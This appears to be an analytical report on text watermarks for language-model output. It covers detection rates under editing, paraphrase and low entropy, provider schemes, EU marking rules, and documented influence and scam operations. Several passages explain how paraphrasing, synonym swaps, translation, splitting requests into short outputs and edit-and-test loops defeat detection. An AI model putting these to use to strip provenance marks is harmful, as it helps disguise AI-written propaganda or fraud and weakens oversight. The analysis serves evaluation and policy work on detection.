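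These estimates could be well off. OpenAI counted words, whereas the formula uses tokens, and a synonym may have more or fewer tokens than the word it replaces. Passages also differ in how much signal they start with. The conversion from detection rates to average z-scores can be checked against OpenAI's results for unedited psychology texts, which were detected about 95 percent of the time at 400 tokens and 80 percent at 200. Halving the length should divide the average z-score by 1.41, but the conversion gives a factor of only 1.25. A wider spread of scores among passages would explain this, and would also mean that less of the signal survived editing than estimated.

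Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss with the Gumbel method in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*. They had OPT-1.3B continue 1,000 web texts for 400 tokens each at a temperature of 0.3, and also set the false positive rate at 1 percent. Replacing 5 percent of the tokens with dictionary synonyms lowered detection from 87.8 to 64.7 percent. Converting these rates gives average z-scores of 3.5 and 2.7, so about 77 percent of the signal remained, which matches the formula for a context of four tokens.

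When the same number of replacements was made to the tokens with the strongest watermark signal, detection dropped to 30.2 percent. Finding those tokens requires the key, so an ordinary user could not target them this precisely. The result is closer to a worst case than to what ordinary editing would do, but it shows that the position of the edits can matter as much as their number.

### The margin above the threshold

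Editing removes a share of the watermark signal but doesn't change the detection threshold. A passage can lose half its signal and still be detectable only if it starts far above the threshold. The table applies the shares of the signal estimated to survive in OpenAI's test, 73 and 37 percent, to passages with different average z-scores. The second row shows OpenAI's results, and the others are calculated at the same false positive rate.

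| Average z-score before editing | Detected unedited | 10% of words replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 74% |
| 3.7 (OpenAI's test) | 92% | 66% | 17% |
| 3 | 75% | 45% | 11% |
| 2 | 37% | 19% | 6% |

The news-like passages in the first green-list paper had an average score of about 8 with only 200 tokens. Before editing, they are hardly easier to detect than passages that score 5, because the detector finds nearly all of both. The difference appears only after editing, so a provider that tests unedited text may not notice how small the margin is for its more predictable outputs.

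A low-entropy passage contains less watermark evidence to begin with, so editing removes less in absolute terms, but even a small loss can prevent detection. Code is the clearest example. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best detector of Huang and colleagues found 63.9 percent of unedited HumanEval programs, even with the original prompt. Detection of OpenAI's passages fell to about the same rate only after a tenth of their words had changed. If editing removed the same share of the programs' signal as it did of those passages' signal, detection would fall to around 36 percent. This is an extrapolation, since neither team tested edited programs in these experiments. Benchmarks often omit such tests too. Piet and colleagues, for instance, measured resistance to editing on book reports, stories and news articles, and used coding problems only as an additional check on the watermarks.

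Edits to predictable text are also unlikely to be random. Replacing a bracket or keyword in a program usually breaks it, and changing the figures in a report usually makes it false. The words people can safely change are often the ones the model could have chosen differently, and those tokens carry the watermark.

In the earlier example, one token in ten is free and the rest are forced. If the watermark now uses a context of two tokens and a user changes 5 percent of all tokens at random, 86 percent of the signal survives. If the same number of changes all fall on free tokens, half of the free tokens are lost, and some of the others lose their evidence because a changed token was in their context. This leaves about 45 percent of the signal. An essay contains many more free tokens, so the same amount of editing would affect a much smaller share of them.

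### How edits and entropy combine

The theory treats editing and low entropy as similar losses. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee model an edited text as a mixture in which a share of the positions keeps its link to the key and the rest behaves like unmarked text. For textGrain's default configuration and fairly predictable text, the available evidence grows as

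length × (surviving share)² × (uncertainty)²

Uncertainty here is the probability that the next token is not the model's first choice. The detector needs four times as much text if either this uncertainty or the share of tokens that survive editing is halved, and sixteen times as much if both are.

The Gumbel method can detect watermarks better in uniformly predictable text if the detector uses a different score from Aaronson's, as Lattimore found for unedited passages. Li and colleagues proved a similar result for edited text. With the best possible test, detection strength falls only in proportion to the text's uncertainty, but it still falls with the square of the share of watermarked text that survives editing.

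They also built a practical test, Tr-GoF, that achieves this rate without knowing how heavily someone edited the text:

1. The detector converts each token's score to a p-value.
2. It compares the distribution of all the p-values with the even spread expected in unmarked text.
3. It looks for the part of the range where the two differ most, leaving out the most extreme values because they make the result unstable.

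A few surviving tokens with very high scores can stand out in this comparison, but a sum may bury them among hundreds of random scores. In the experiment with OPT-1.3B, Tr-GoF improved on the usual sum, most clearly when the edits had affected the strongest tokens. It can't improve on the sum for textGrain's default configuration. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that the sum already reaches the detection limit there, because textGrain leaves less evidence in nearly forced tokens. Both proofs concern very long texts, not 400-token passages.

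### Paraphrase and the value of longer texts

Kirchenbauer and colleagues first released their reliability study in 2023, when researchers disagreed about whether a watermark could survive serious rewriting. They watermarked text from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model using a green-list scheme (γ = 0.25, δ = 2), then had GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a specialised paraphrasing model, rewrite it. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

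Before paraphrasing, the AUC was above 0.999. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 for passages of about 200 tokens. For passages of 600 tokens it fell by less than 0.1, even though the paraphrases were shorter, at about 500 tokens for Dipper and 300 for GPT-3.5. The watermark survived in part because a paraphrase usually repeats some phrases and long words from the original. A detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still have a low detection rate at a strict false positive rate, so these AUCs alone don't show that paraphrased text can be detected reliably.

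Volunteers who deliberately tried to remove the watermark weakened it more than the models did. They worked from answers that the chatbot Vicuna had written to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still usually detect the watermark after about 800 tokens, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

They explain the benefit of length with a formula. If rewriting leaves each token more likely to be green than in unmarked text by a fraction r, the average passage reaches a given z-score after

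T = z²(1 − γ) / (γr²)

tokens. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, a rewritten text with 35 percent green tokens has r = 0.4 and reaches z = 4 after 300 tokens. At 30 percent, r is 0.2 and the length rises to 1,200. The volunteers' result of about 800 tokens corresponds to a green share of between 31 and 32 percent, which is not far above the 25 percent expected by chance.

Other studies found larger or smaller losses, depending on the watermark and how they measured detection. Piet and colleagues reported that paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 removed about half of the watermarks from the best scheme they compared. According to BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*, OpenAI said in 2024 that an earlier text watermark withstood local changes, including paraphrasing, but was less robust when a translation system or another model reworked the whole text. The 2026 results, for a different watermark,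 are less favourable even for local changes. Rijo writes that textGrain's signal mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text.

Mixing watermarked text into a longer human document damages the watermark less than paraphrasing does, because the copied passages stay intact. A detector can search for the stretch with the highest score instead of testing the whole document. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues placed 150 watermarked tokens in a human text to make a 600-token passage, the AUC stayed above 0.95. *TextSeal* reports confident detection even when only a tenth of a document is watermarked. However, the copied stretch must contain enough free choices for detection, since the surrounding human text adds no watermarked choices.

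Longer texts help less when entropy is low. In the earlier green-list example, prose made entirely of free tokens needed about 90 tokens for an expected z-score of 4, while text with one free token in ten needed about 9,000. If editing leaves 37 percent of the signal, the required length grows by a factor of 1/0.37², or about 7.3. The prose then needs roughly 660 tokens, the length of a short article. The predictable text needs about 66,000, or 6,600 if the detector can identify the free tokens and count only those, and few scripts or form letters are that long.

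## What providers report about watermarks in use

Five AI companies have published watermarks for their models' text. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use theirs in products, Meta has released code for its TextSeal watermarks, and Mistral presented a method called Keyrings on 2 December 2026. All of these methods are distortion-free, so none can influence a fully determined token. The companies differ in how much the key determines the choice of other tokens, which text they mark, and how much they disclose about detection.

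### SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

Google was using SynthID-Text in Gemini by 2024, about two years before its competitors began marking text. According to InfoQ (2026), Google has released an open-source version that works with software from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anyone can use it to watermark the output of an openly available model with their own key.

According to Anthropic, Google served a watermarked model to part of Gemini's traffic and compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of the unwatermarked model. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference in the test, which Dathathri and colleagues say covered nearly 20 million responses. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

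These are good tests of quality, but they did not measure detection. Low-entropy text would pass them most easily, because the watermark cannot influence the words and so does not reduce their quality.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic announced it in August 2026 for new models and said older ones would follow over the next few months. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark applies worldwide to all text from these models, including code written with Claude Code and answers customers get through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic chose worldwide coverage because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

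Anthropic acknowledges that low entropy limits watermarking. When a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached "Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark has no word choice to influence. The company writes that code generally has less watermarking than other text, although comments in the code leave some room for it.

Anthropic also states that the watermark "isn't applied" where an exact output is required. This may happen without the software recognising such places and switching the watermark off, because the watermark weakens by itself as the model becomes more certain. BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that a token with a probability of 94 percent fills nearly every slot in the tournament and wins whatever its random bits are. If a single alternative has the other 6 percent, the first round raises the chance that the winner's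 bit is 1 by only 2.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for an even choice between two words.

Proofreading leaves even less to detect. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the corrections are the only places where it had a choice. Suppose it returns a 1,000-token essay with 20 corrected tokens, each an even choice between two options. With the Gumbel method, for which the calculation is simplest, the corrections add about 10 points to a total score whose standard deviation in unmarked text is about 32, so z is 0.3. Even a detector given the locations of the corrections would reach a z of only 2.2, just below the threshold for a 1 percent false positive rate.

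Claude generates every word of a translation, so if a person writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the English text is fully watermarked even though all the ideas are the person's own. Anthropic warns that a detected mark does not show that Claude was the original author.

Anthropic also cautions on the support page that text from six of the older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from its default value. Anthropic gives no reason, but lower temperatures and tighter top-p or top-k limits remove choices that a distortion-free watermark needs. Developers often lower the temperature for code or data extraction, where they want consistent results, so the exception probably affects text that was already hard to watermark.

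Neither of Anthropic's pages gives a detection rate for any kind of text. Laboratory results for SynthID-Text are only a rough guide, because they come from other models and Anthropic has not published the settings of its own version.

### textGrain's entropy budget

In the plain Gumbel method, the key determines every token choice, so repeated questions get identical answers. To avoid this, providers leave part of each choice to fresh randomness, which gives the detector no evidence. OpenAI's textGrain controls this trade-off with an entropy budget, the share of each token's entropy that the key may use.

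In an interview with 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, Xiang Li, the first author of the textGrain technical report, explained the watermark with an example. A model about to describe the weather gives "warm" and "cold" a probability of 50 percent each. Half of all possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70 percent, and the other half lower it to 30 percent. The two words remain equally likely across all keys, although any one key favours one word while leaving the other possible.

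An even choice has 1 bit of entropy and a 70 to 30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the key has used up 0.12 bits, or 12 percent of the original. A plain Gumbel watermark would use up all of the original entropy.

A real vocabulary has far more than two words, so textGrain first sorts the tokens into blocks. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee and Sander and colleagues describe the method as follows:

1. The key and the preceding tokens determine how the software divides the vocabulary into blocks. They also fill a table with random numbers, with one row for each block and a fixed number of columns, and select one of the columns.
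2. The software adds up the model's probabilities within each block.
3. It spreads each block's probability over the columns, so that every column has the same total. Cells with high random numbers get more, but only as far as the entropy budget allows.
4. It draws a block according to the shares in the selected column, using fresh randomness.
5. It draws a token from that block according to the model's own probabilities.

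Step 3 is an optimal transport problem, like the one in SimplexWater and HeavyWater. It only moves a block's probability between columns, so each block's total probability, averaged over the columns, stays the same. This makes the method distortion-free. Detection requires the key and the text but not the model. For each token, the detector finds the random number in the selected column for that token's block, then adds up scores much like those of the Gumbel method.

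The budget is a percentage of the entropy, so it shrinks as the entropy does. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 99 percent and one alternative 1 percent, which is 0.08 bits of entropy. A budget of 12 percent then lets the key move the alternative's probability by only about one percentage point in either direction, compared with 20 points in the weather example. A simple count of how often the favoured word appears would reach an expected z of 4 after 100 tokens if every choice in the text were like the weather example, but would need about 40,000 tokens if every choice were 99 to 1.

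Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee traced part of this weakness to the table. With a fixed number of columns, textGrain needs more text than the Gumbel method as the model becomes more certain, even with the best possible detector. They ruled out the budget as the cause by building a small artificial watermark that uses the same amount of entropy and remains detectable where textGrain does not. More columns would help textGrain, provided the budget is not too small, but OpenAI would need a different detector because summing scores does not capture the extra evidence. The results describe how the required length grows in very long texts, so they do not show how much these changes would help with a 400-token answer.

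According to 樊, OpenAI tested its Astra model on several benchmarks with the watermark on and found no practically meaningful loss of performance. Li cautioned that settings tuned on English would not transfer directly to Chinese, because the languages differ in vocabulary and in how predictable their text is, and that the budget would have to be adjusted again.

### What OpenAI's detection rates imply

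OpenAI applies textGrain by default to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Developers elsewhere can switch it on for selected models. Rijo notes that the company doesn't name those models or explain what makes a text eligible.

OpenAI's main figures are for psychology. At a target false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages and about 95 percent of 400-token passages. For mathematics, the company calls the rates "substantially lower" but gives no percentages in the text of its announcement.

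The psychology detection rates rise less with length than theory predicts. Converting them in the same way as the editing results gives an average z-score of 3.2 at the shorter length and 4.0 at twice that length. Doubling the length should have raised the average to 4.5 and the detection rate to 98 percent.

Rounding could account for most of the gap. If the exact rates were 77.5 and 97.5 percent, the average z-score would grow by a factor of 1.39, close to √2. If the published rates are accurate, a likely explanation is that the model has more free choices in some passages than in others. Suppose the expected z-score of a 200-token passage averages 3.4, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between passages. At 400 tokens, the average rises to 4.8, but the standard deviation also rises to 1.1. Combined with the random variation within each passage, this gives detection rates of 80 percent at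 200 tokens and 95 percent at 400.

On these assumptions, the detector would miss the most predictable passages much more often than the average suggests. A 400-token passage two standard deviations below average would have an expected z-score of 2.5. The detector would miss about four in ten such passages, compared with one in 20 overall. Passages could vary this much even within psychology, which is a fairly wordy subject.

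Another possible explanation is the fall in entropy that Yang and colleagues measured over the course of an answer. The two rates alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

The same calculation can illustrate what "substantially lower" might mean for mathematics, although OpenAI's announcement does not say how much less uncertain the model was. According to Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's analysis, textGrain's z-score is roughly proportional to the model's uncertainty about each token. If a mathematical answer had half the uncertainty of the psychology text, the expected z-score would fall to 1.6 for 200-token passages and 2.0 for 400-token passages. The detector would then find about 23 percent of the shorter passages and 37 percent of the longer ones. Passages would have to be 1,600 tokens long to match the 95 percent detection rate for psychology.

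### TextSeal and Keyrings use several keys

Meta and Mistral both started from the Gumbel method and added keys so that repeated answers would vary. *TextSeal*, which Meta published in May 2026, describes a system that has two keys and picks one at random for each token. The detector cannot determine which key was used for each token, so it averages the scores under both.

This randomness weakens the evidence somewhat. Only one of the two scores carries a signal, so averaging them halves the excess over unmarked text but reduces the random variation only by a factor of √2. The z-score is therefore lower by a factor of √2, and TextSeal needs about twice as much text as a single-key Gumbel watermark to reach the same z-score.

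TextSeal's detector makes up for part of the loss by weighting each token according to its entropy, as estimated by a smaller language model. The weights range from 0.1 for the token with the lowest entropy in the passage to 1 for the token with the highest.

Suppose 20 tokens in a 200-token passage are even choices between two words and the other 180 are forced. With a single key and equal weights, the Gumbel test gives an expected z of 0.7. TextSeal's weights raise it to 2.1, close to the 2.2 that a detector would reach by ignoring the forced tokens. With two keys, the weighted test gives 1.5. The weighted results assume correct entropy estimates, which are harder to obtain when the prompt is missing.

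Meta reports that TextSeal increased sampling time by at most 0.3 percent. Users compared 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages and saw no difference in quality, and the model maintained its accuracy on 12 benchmarks. The watermark also leaves a detectable trace in a second model trained on the watermarked outputs. Meta presents this as a way to discover unauthorised copying of its models.

In October 2026, Sander and colleagues replaced the random switching with a method that uses both keys for every token:

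1. For each candidate token, the software converts the two keys' random numbers into values from a bell curve.
2. It adds the two values and divides by √2. The result has the same distribution as a single key's value, so the pair acts as one combined key.
3. It mixes in fresh noise, which makes repeated answers vary.
4. It converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1 and applies the Gumbel rule.

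The detector has the combined key, so it does not have to average a useful score with a useless one. This version, TextSeal2, had a detection rate 8 to 22 percentage points higher than TextSeal's on 100-token answers, with the variety of answers held equal and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The gain comes from using the same entropy more efficiently, so TextSeal2 should also help with moderately predictable text, but forced tokens still contribute nothing to detection.

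Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes software that gets its randomness from the choice of keys. The software has a collection of keyrings, each holding several keys, and secretly picks one keyring for each request. A user who repeats a question will usually get a different keyring and so a different answer. The software can optionally mix in fresh noise too, as TextSeal2 does.

More keyrings bring more variety but make detection harder. If the detector tries 64 keyrings separately, the largest number in Mistral's tests, each test needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 64,000 to keep the overall rate at 0.1 percent. This raises the threshold from a z-score of 3.1 to about 4.2, so the average passage must be roughly 80 percent longer to reach it. This estimate uses a textbook correction, and Mistral's actual procedure may be more efficient.

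Mistral's detector, TextOrca, groups tokens by probability and gives the groups different weights. In unmarked text, each token's score follows a known distribution whatever its weight, so the detector can calculate an exact upper limit on the chance that such text would score as high as the text being tested. This removes the need to set the threshold using a collection of human texts. TextOrca also found more watermarked answers than TextSeal's own detector when both examined the same TextSeal outputs, which shows that the choice of weights affects detection even when the watermark is the same.

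Mistral reports detection rates of 91 to 95 percent for 256-token outputs of its ML4 model, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The range covers the versions with and without extra noise, but does not separate predictable answers from freely worded ones. Mistral also checked the method's mathematical guarantees with the proof assistant Lean. Such proofs can establish that the watermark preserves the model's token probabilities and that the false positive rate stays below its limit, but the detection rate depends on the text.

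### Why the providers' rankings disagree

Each of these companies reports that its own method does at least as well as the alternatives it tested. OpenAI states that textGrain "matched or exceeded" other approaches, including SynthID for text, but gives no figures. Mistral ranks Keyrings ahead of SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. Meta's two papers report conflicting results for TextSeal, its earlier watermark. In the May paper, TextSeal beat SynthID-Text at every level of variety tested, but in the October paper, SynthID-Text was eight percentage points ahead.

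In the first of the two Meta tests, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 400-token answers at a temperature of 0.8. In the second, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B wrote 200-token answers at a temperature of 1. Both tests used questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so changing the model and settings may be enough to reverse a ranking.

The table shows Meta's October results at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The settings used for each method gave about the same variety of answers. The second column of results is for speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model.

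| Watermark | Ordinary generation | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67%, or 84% with its own, slower procedure |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

With ordinary generation, the differences between SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 are within the margin of error of 2 to 4 points. The differences are much clearer with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the proposals up to some point and supplies the next token itself, then the process repeats. In Meta's experiments, the large model supplied about a third of the text.

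Those tokens must follow a different distribution from the one the small model used, so simply reusing the same random numbers would distort the text. In the main comparison, Meta drew these tokens with an independent key for SynthID-Text and textGrain, so they add nothing to the main watermark. By the usual conversion, SynthID-Text's average z-score fell from 4.3 to 3.1. This 28 percent loss of signal was enough to cut detection from 89 to 50 percent. TextSeal2 avoids most of the loss by reusing the randomness left in each number after the first draw.

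The result need not apply to Gemini or Claude, whose providers may combine the watermark with speculative decoding differently. But it shows that how a company runs its model can affect detection as much as the choice of watermark. In code, the large model would probably accept more of the smaller model's proposed tokens. It would tend to replace tokens on which the two models disagreed, and these are often the ones with several plausible alternatives, which provide most of the evidence for the watermark.

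Figures from different providers are even harder to compare. OpenAI detected its watermark in 80 percent of 200-token passages at a false positive rate of 1 percent. At Meta's stricter rate of 0.1 percent, it would have detected between 53 and 60 percent of the same passages, depending on how much they differ in entropy. Yet Meta detected textGrain in 89 percent of 200-token answers. Qwen3.5-9B may have written less predictable text than OpenAI's model, or Meta may have used a larger entropy budget.

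Mistral's figures are also lower than expected. Meta's 91 percent for TextSeal2 at 200 tokens should rise to about 97 percent at 256 tokens, but Mistral ranks TextSeal2 below Keyrings, which reached 91 to 95 percent at 256 tokens. The likely reasons are again more predictable text or a stricter requirement for varied answers. Customers therefore cannot assume that any of these percentages applies to their own documents.

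### Who can run the detectors

Outsiders could settle some of these questions if they had access to the detectors. OpenAI's tools for checking images and audio are open to everyone, but it gives access to its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case. Rijo reports that the company kept the text detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives. OpenAI describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

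Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Access is open to applications from regulators, law enforcement, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some companies that have to check marks on their own Claude outputs. Google launched its SynthID Detector in May 2025, but the newsletter writer mvidmar reports that a year later it was still open only to journalists, researchers and media professionals on a waiting list.

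Providers have some reason to restrict access to their detectors. With unlimited access, someone could keep changing a text until the detector no longer flagged it, and a school might treat a single positive result as proof of cheating. But the restrictions prevent most people who receive a suspicious text from checking it themselves, and they would need a different detector for each provider.

Meta's two-key design would let a provider publish one key, so that anyone could run a basic test, and keep the other for full verification. In TextSeal2, the public test uses only about 70 percent of the signal, so it needs roughly twice as much text as the full test. Predictable text may already be too short for the full test, so the public would have little chance of finding a watermark in it.

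Researchers can already run the open-source code for SynthID-Text and TextSeal on openly available models and measure detection on code, mathematics or any other text they choose. OpenAI plans to release the code for textGrain as well. Researchers cannot reproduce the behaviour of Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT this way, because it depends on the production model's probabilities and on watermark settings that the companies have not published.

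The providers' headline results do not cover jailbroken or otherwise harmful answers. The published rates come mostly from explanations and other ordinary prose, which are probably more like a propaganda article than malicious code. An approved researcher could fill this gap by testing a watermarked model's harmful answers alongside comparable harmless ones. OpenAI's detector shows only whether it found a watermark, not how close a missed passage came to the threshold, so the researcher would need a fair number of passages. If the true detection rate fell from 80 percent for harmless answers to 60 percent for harmful ones, testing about 80 answers of each kind would give a four-in-five chance of noticing the difference.

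## Documented misuse compared with what watermarks and European rules cover

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to their systems' outputs and to make it possible to detect that AI generated or altered them. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to guidelines the European Commission (2026) published in July. Providers that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

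The article also requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as technically feasible for the type of content. This qualification matters for low-entropy text, which no provider can watermark reliably.

### The 200-token rule

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns the general duty into specific steps. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign it must still obey the article and prove their compliance in some other way.

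Signatories have to watermark free-form text, such as a chat answer, if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). Shorter text is exempt because current methods often cannot mark it with even basic reliability. The threshold is not cautious, since OpenAI's detector missed about one in five psychology passages of exactly 200 tokens. The drafters expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Code, will review the Code at least every two years, according to the Q&A on the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page.

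Text in a Word, PDF or HTML file needs a second mark, a digitally signed statement in the file's metadata that an AI system generated or altered the content. The signature doesn't depend on the text's entropy, so it works as well for a form letter as for a short story. But copying the text out of the file removes the signature and leaves only the watermark.

The Code sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider could watermark every form letter of more than 200 tokens, as the Code requires, and still have a detector that misses most of them. Signatories must measure their error rates on texts of varied length and subject, but they may use their own tests until common benchmarks exist. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, lists the missing benchmarks among the issues the Code leaves open, along with how national authorities will judge compliance.

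The table combines the Code with the Commission's guidelines.

| Output | Does the provider have to mark it? |
|---|---|
| Chat answer of more than 200 tokens | Yes, with a watermark |
| Chat answer of fewer than 200 tokens | No |
| Text in a Word, PDF or HTML file | Yes, with signed metadata, and with a watermark unless the text is very short |
| Summary, or a rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |
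| Translation, or correction of grammar and spelling | No |
| Source code and configuration files, usually including comments | No |
| Messages between machines that no person sees | No |

The Commission excluded source code because Article 50(2) is meant to protect people from deception and code is written for computers to execute, not because code has low entropy. The exclusion still exempts one of the kinds of text in which watermarks are hardest to detect. It also applies to coding assignments, which were among Kirchenbauer and colleagues' original reasons for proposing a watermark. Anthropic watermarks code even though the article does not require it.

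A mark that satisfies the law shows which system produced a text, but not who used the system. Under the guidelines, providers should not process information about the content's creator for marking or detection. A positive result can therefore lead the police to a company, but they would still need the company's account records to find the customer.

Providers normally have to offer a free detector to anyone who might see the content. For watermarks in free-form text, the Code lets them limit access to verified experts, because the results can be misleading. These experts include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups. The restriction is supposed to end once text detectors become more reliable.

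By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a readable signal in the text showing which detector to use. Until then, an investigator who does not know which model wrote a text may have to try one provider's detector after another. Five independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1 percent, would together wrongly flag about 5 percent of human-written texts.

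### The Commission's study of text marking

The Commission had also paid for an expert review of the available methods, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), which graded five approaches on five-point scales. The grades are Puccetti's own judgements of published research, not the results of new tests or the Commission's official view.

Watermarking received the second-highest grade for detecting generic text but only the middle grade, "domain-dependent", for working consistently across subjects and styles. Puccetti's main example is code, which has strict syntax and few synonyms. Under the grade's definition, domain dependence comes from development constraints such as training data. A provider could fix those, but not the syntax of a programming language.

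Signed metadata received the top grade for consistency, and logging came second. Logging, which Aaronson also considered, keeps a searchable archive of outputs. It can identify predictable text of reasonable length even when a watermark cannot, although a match may prove little, as with Aaronson's list of primes. Puccetti suggests that general-purpose chatbots could use logging in addition to watermarks.

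The Code allows logging in addition to marking, but not as a substitute for it. It also requires providers that keep logs to let users control what is logged. This protects honest users' privacy, but people who plan to misuse a model could presumably opt out.

Puccetti concludes that no single approach meets all the legal requirements. Watermarks that survive editing allow the kind of forgery that Christ and Gunn warned about, in which someone edits a watermarked text to make it offensive. Signed metadata prevents this but is easy to remove. A platform investigating abuse therefore cannot conclude from a watermark, even a correctly detected one, that the model wrote the harmful part.

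### Influence operations and the value of pooling posts

Most public evidence of misuse comes from AI companies, which find abusive accounts by monitoring their own services. Their reports therefore contain little information about people who run a model on their own computers. The 2025 cases also predate the watermarks in ChatGPT and Claude, so readers can only infer from them what a watermark might have added.

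OpenAI's June 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an operation in the Philippines that used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short political comments for TikTok and Facebook. Such comments can be worded fairly freely, but each contains little text in which to detect a watermark. OpenAI's later detection figures give a rough idea of how well a watermark would have worked on them.

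A false positive rate of 1 percent requires a z-score threshold of 2.33. With that threshold, the detection rate of 80 percent at 200 tokens corresponds to an average z-score of about 3.2. The z-score grows with the square root of the length. A 40-token comment is a fifth as long, so its expected z-score is 3.2 × √(1/5), or about 1.4. The detector would find about 18 percent of such comments.

If an investigator tests 50 comments from one account together, the combined text has 2,000 tokens and an expected z-score of 3.2 × √10, or about 10, so the detector would almost always find the watermark. Eight comments would be enough for a detection rate of about 95 percent.

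Pooling also allows a much stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the detector would still find the watermark in nearly every set of 50 unedited comments. A rate of 1 percent would produce tens of thousands of false accusations on a platform that checks millions of accounts.

The calculation assumes that one watermarked model wrote all the comments, that nobody edited them, and that their wording is as free as in OpenAI's psychology texts. If synonyms replaced a quarter of the words, the expected z-score for 50 comments would fall to about 3.7, and the detection rate at a 1 percent false positive rate would fall to about 92 percent. If only ten of the 50 comments came from the watermarked model, the z-score would be 2.0 and the detection rate about 37 percent. Repeated slogans and hashtags would lower the detection rate further, because the detector should count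 each repeated phrase only once.

Under the Code's exemption, a provider need not mark a single 40-token comment, so an operator who requests one comment at a time could receive 50 unmarked texts. If the operator requests all 50 in one prompt, the exemption presumably does not apply, because the answer has about 2,000 tokens. Claude's watermark has no such exemption, according to Anthropic's description of its coverage.

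OpenAI applies its watermark by default only in the EU, so an operator in the Philippines would probably receive unmarked text from ChatGPT, even if the comments were aimed at European readers.

Social media platforms are in the best position to pool comments, because they can see an account's full history and its links to other accounts. The Code encourages providers to build their detectors into platforms but does not require it. It does require detection services to delete submitted text immediately after each check, so a provider cannot collect an account's comments over time. The investigator has to submit them together, which in practice means someone must already suspect the account.

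Long articles are much easier to detect. OpenAI's February 2025 threat report describes accounts, probably of Chinese origin, that used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles critical of the United States. Latin American newspapers published some of them. By the same calculation, a watermarked article of 800 tokens would have an expected z-score of 6.3, and the detector would find nearly all such articles. It would still find about half if synonyms replaced a quarter of the words.

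An editor could run that test before publication, and a journalist or fact-checker could run it afterward. But if the operator wrote the article in Chinese and used the model only to translate it, the guidelines would not require a mark. If the model also added new arguments, this exemption would no longer apply. The exemption makes sense for ordinary translations, but it leaves a gap for propaganda written in one language and distributed in many.

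### Phishing and fraud

Fraudulent messages are often shorter and more formulaic than propaganda. OpenAI's June 2025 report describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that offered high pay for trivial online tasks such as liking social media posts. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate short recruitment messages in several languages.

If the wording of a 60-token first message were as free as that of OpenAI's psychology texts, its expected z-score would be 1.7, and a detector would find about 28 percent of such messages. The real rate would probably be lower, because a job offer contains stock phrases, names and figures. The European rules exempt the message because it is very short, and they exempt its translation regardless of length.

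A long scam provides more evidence because someone who exchanges messages with a supposed employer or romantic partner for several weeks may receive thousands of tokens. If a watermarked model wrote 1,000 tokens of freely worded text and the scammer pasted them unchanged, the expected z-score would be about 7. If the model wrote only a quarter of a 1,000-token conversation and the scammer wrote the rest, the expected z-score would be 1.8 and the detection rate about 29 percent.

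A scam victim has the whole conversation but may not have access to a detector. A bank or the police could check the messages for a watermark later, probably after the victim has lost money. Even an early positive result would be weak evidence of fraud, because honest recruiters also use AI to write messages. It would be stronger evidence if the sender claimed to write every message personally, as in a romance scam, although an innocent person might use a translation tool.

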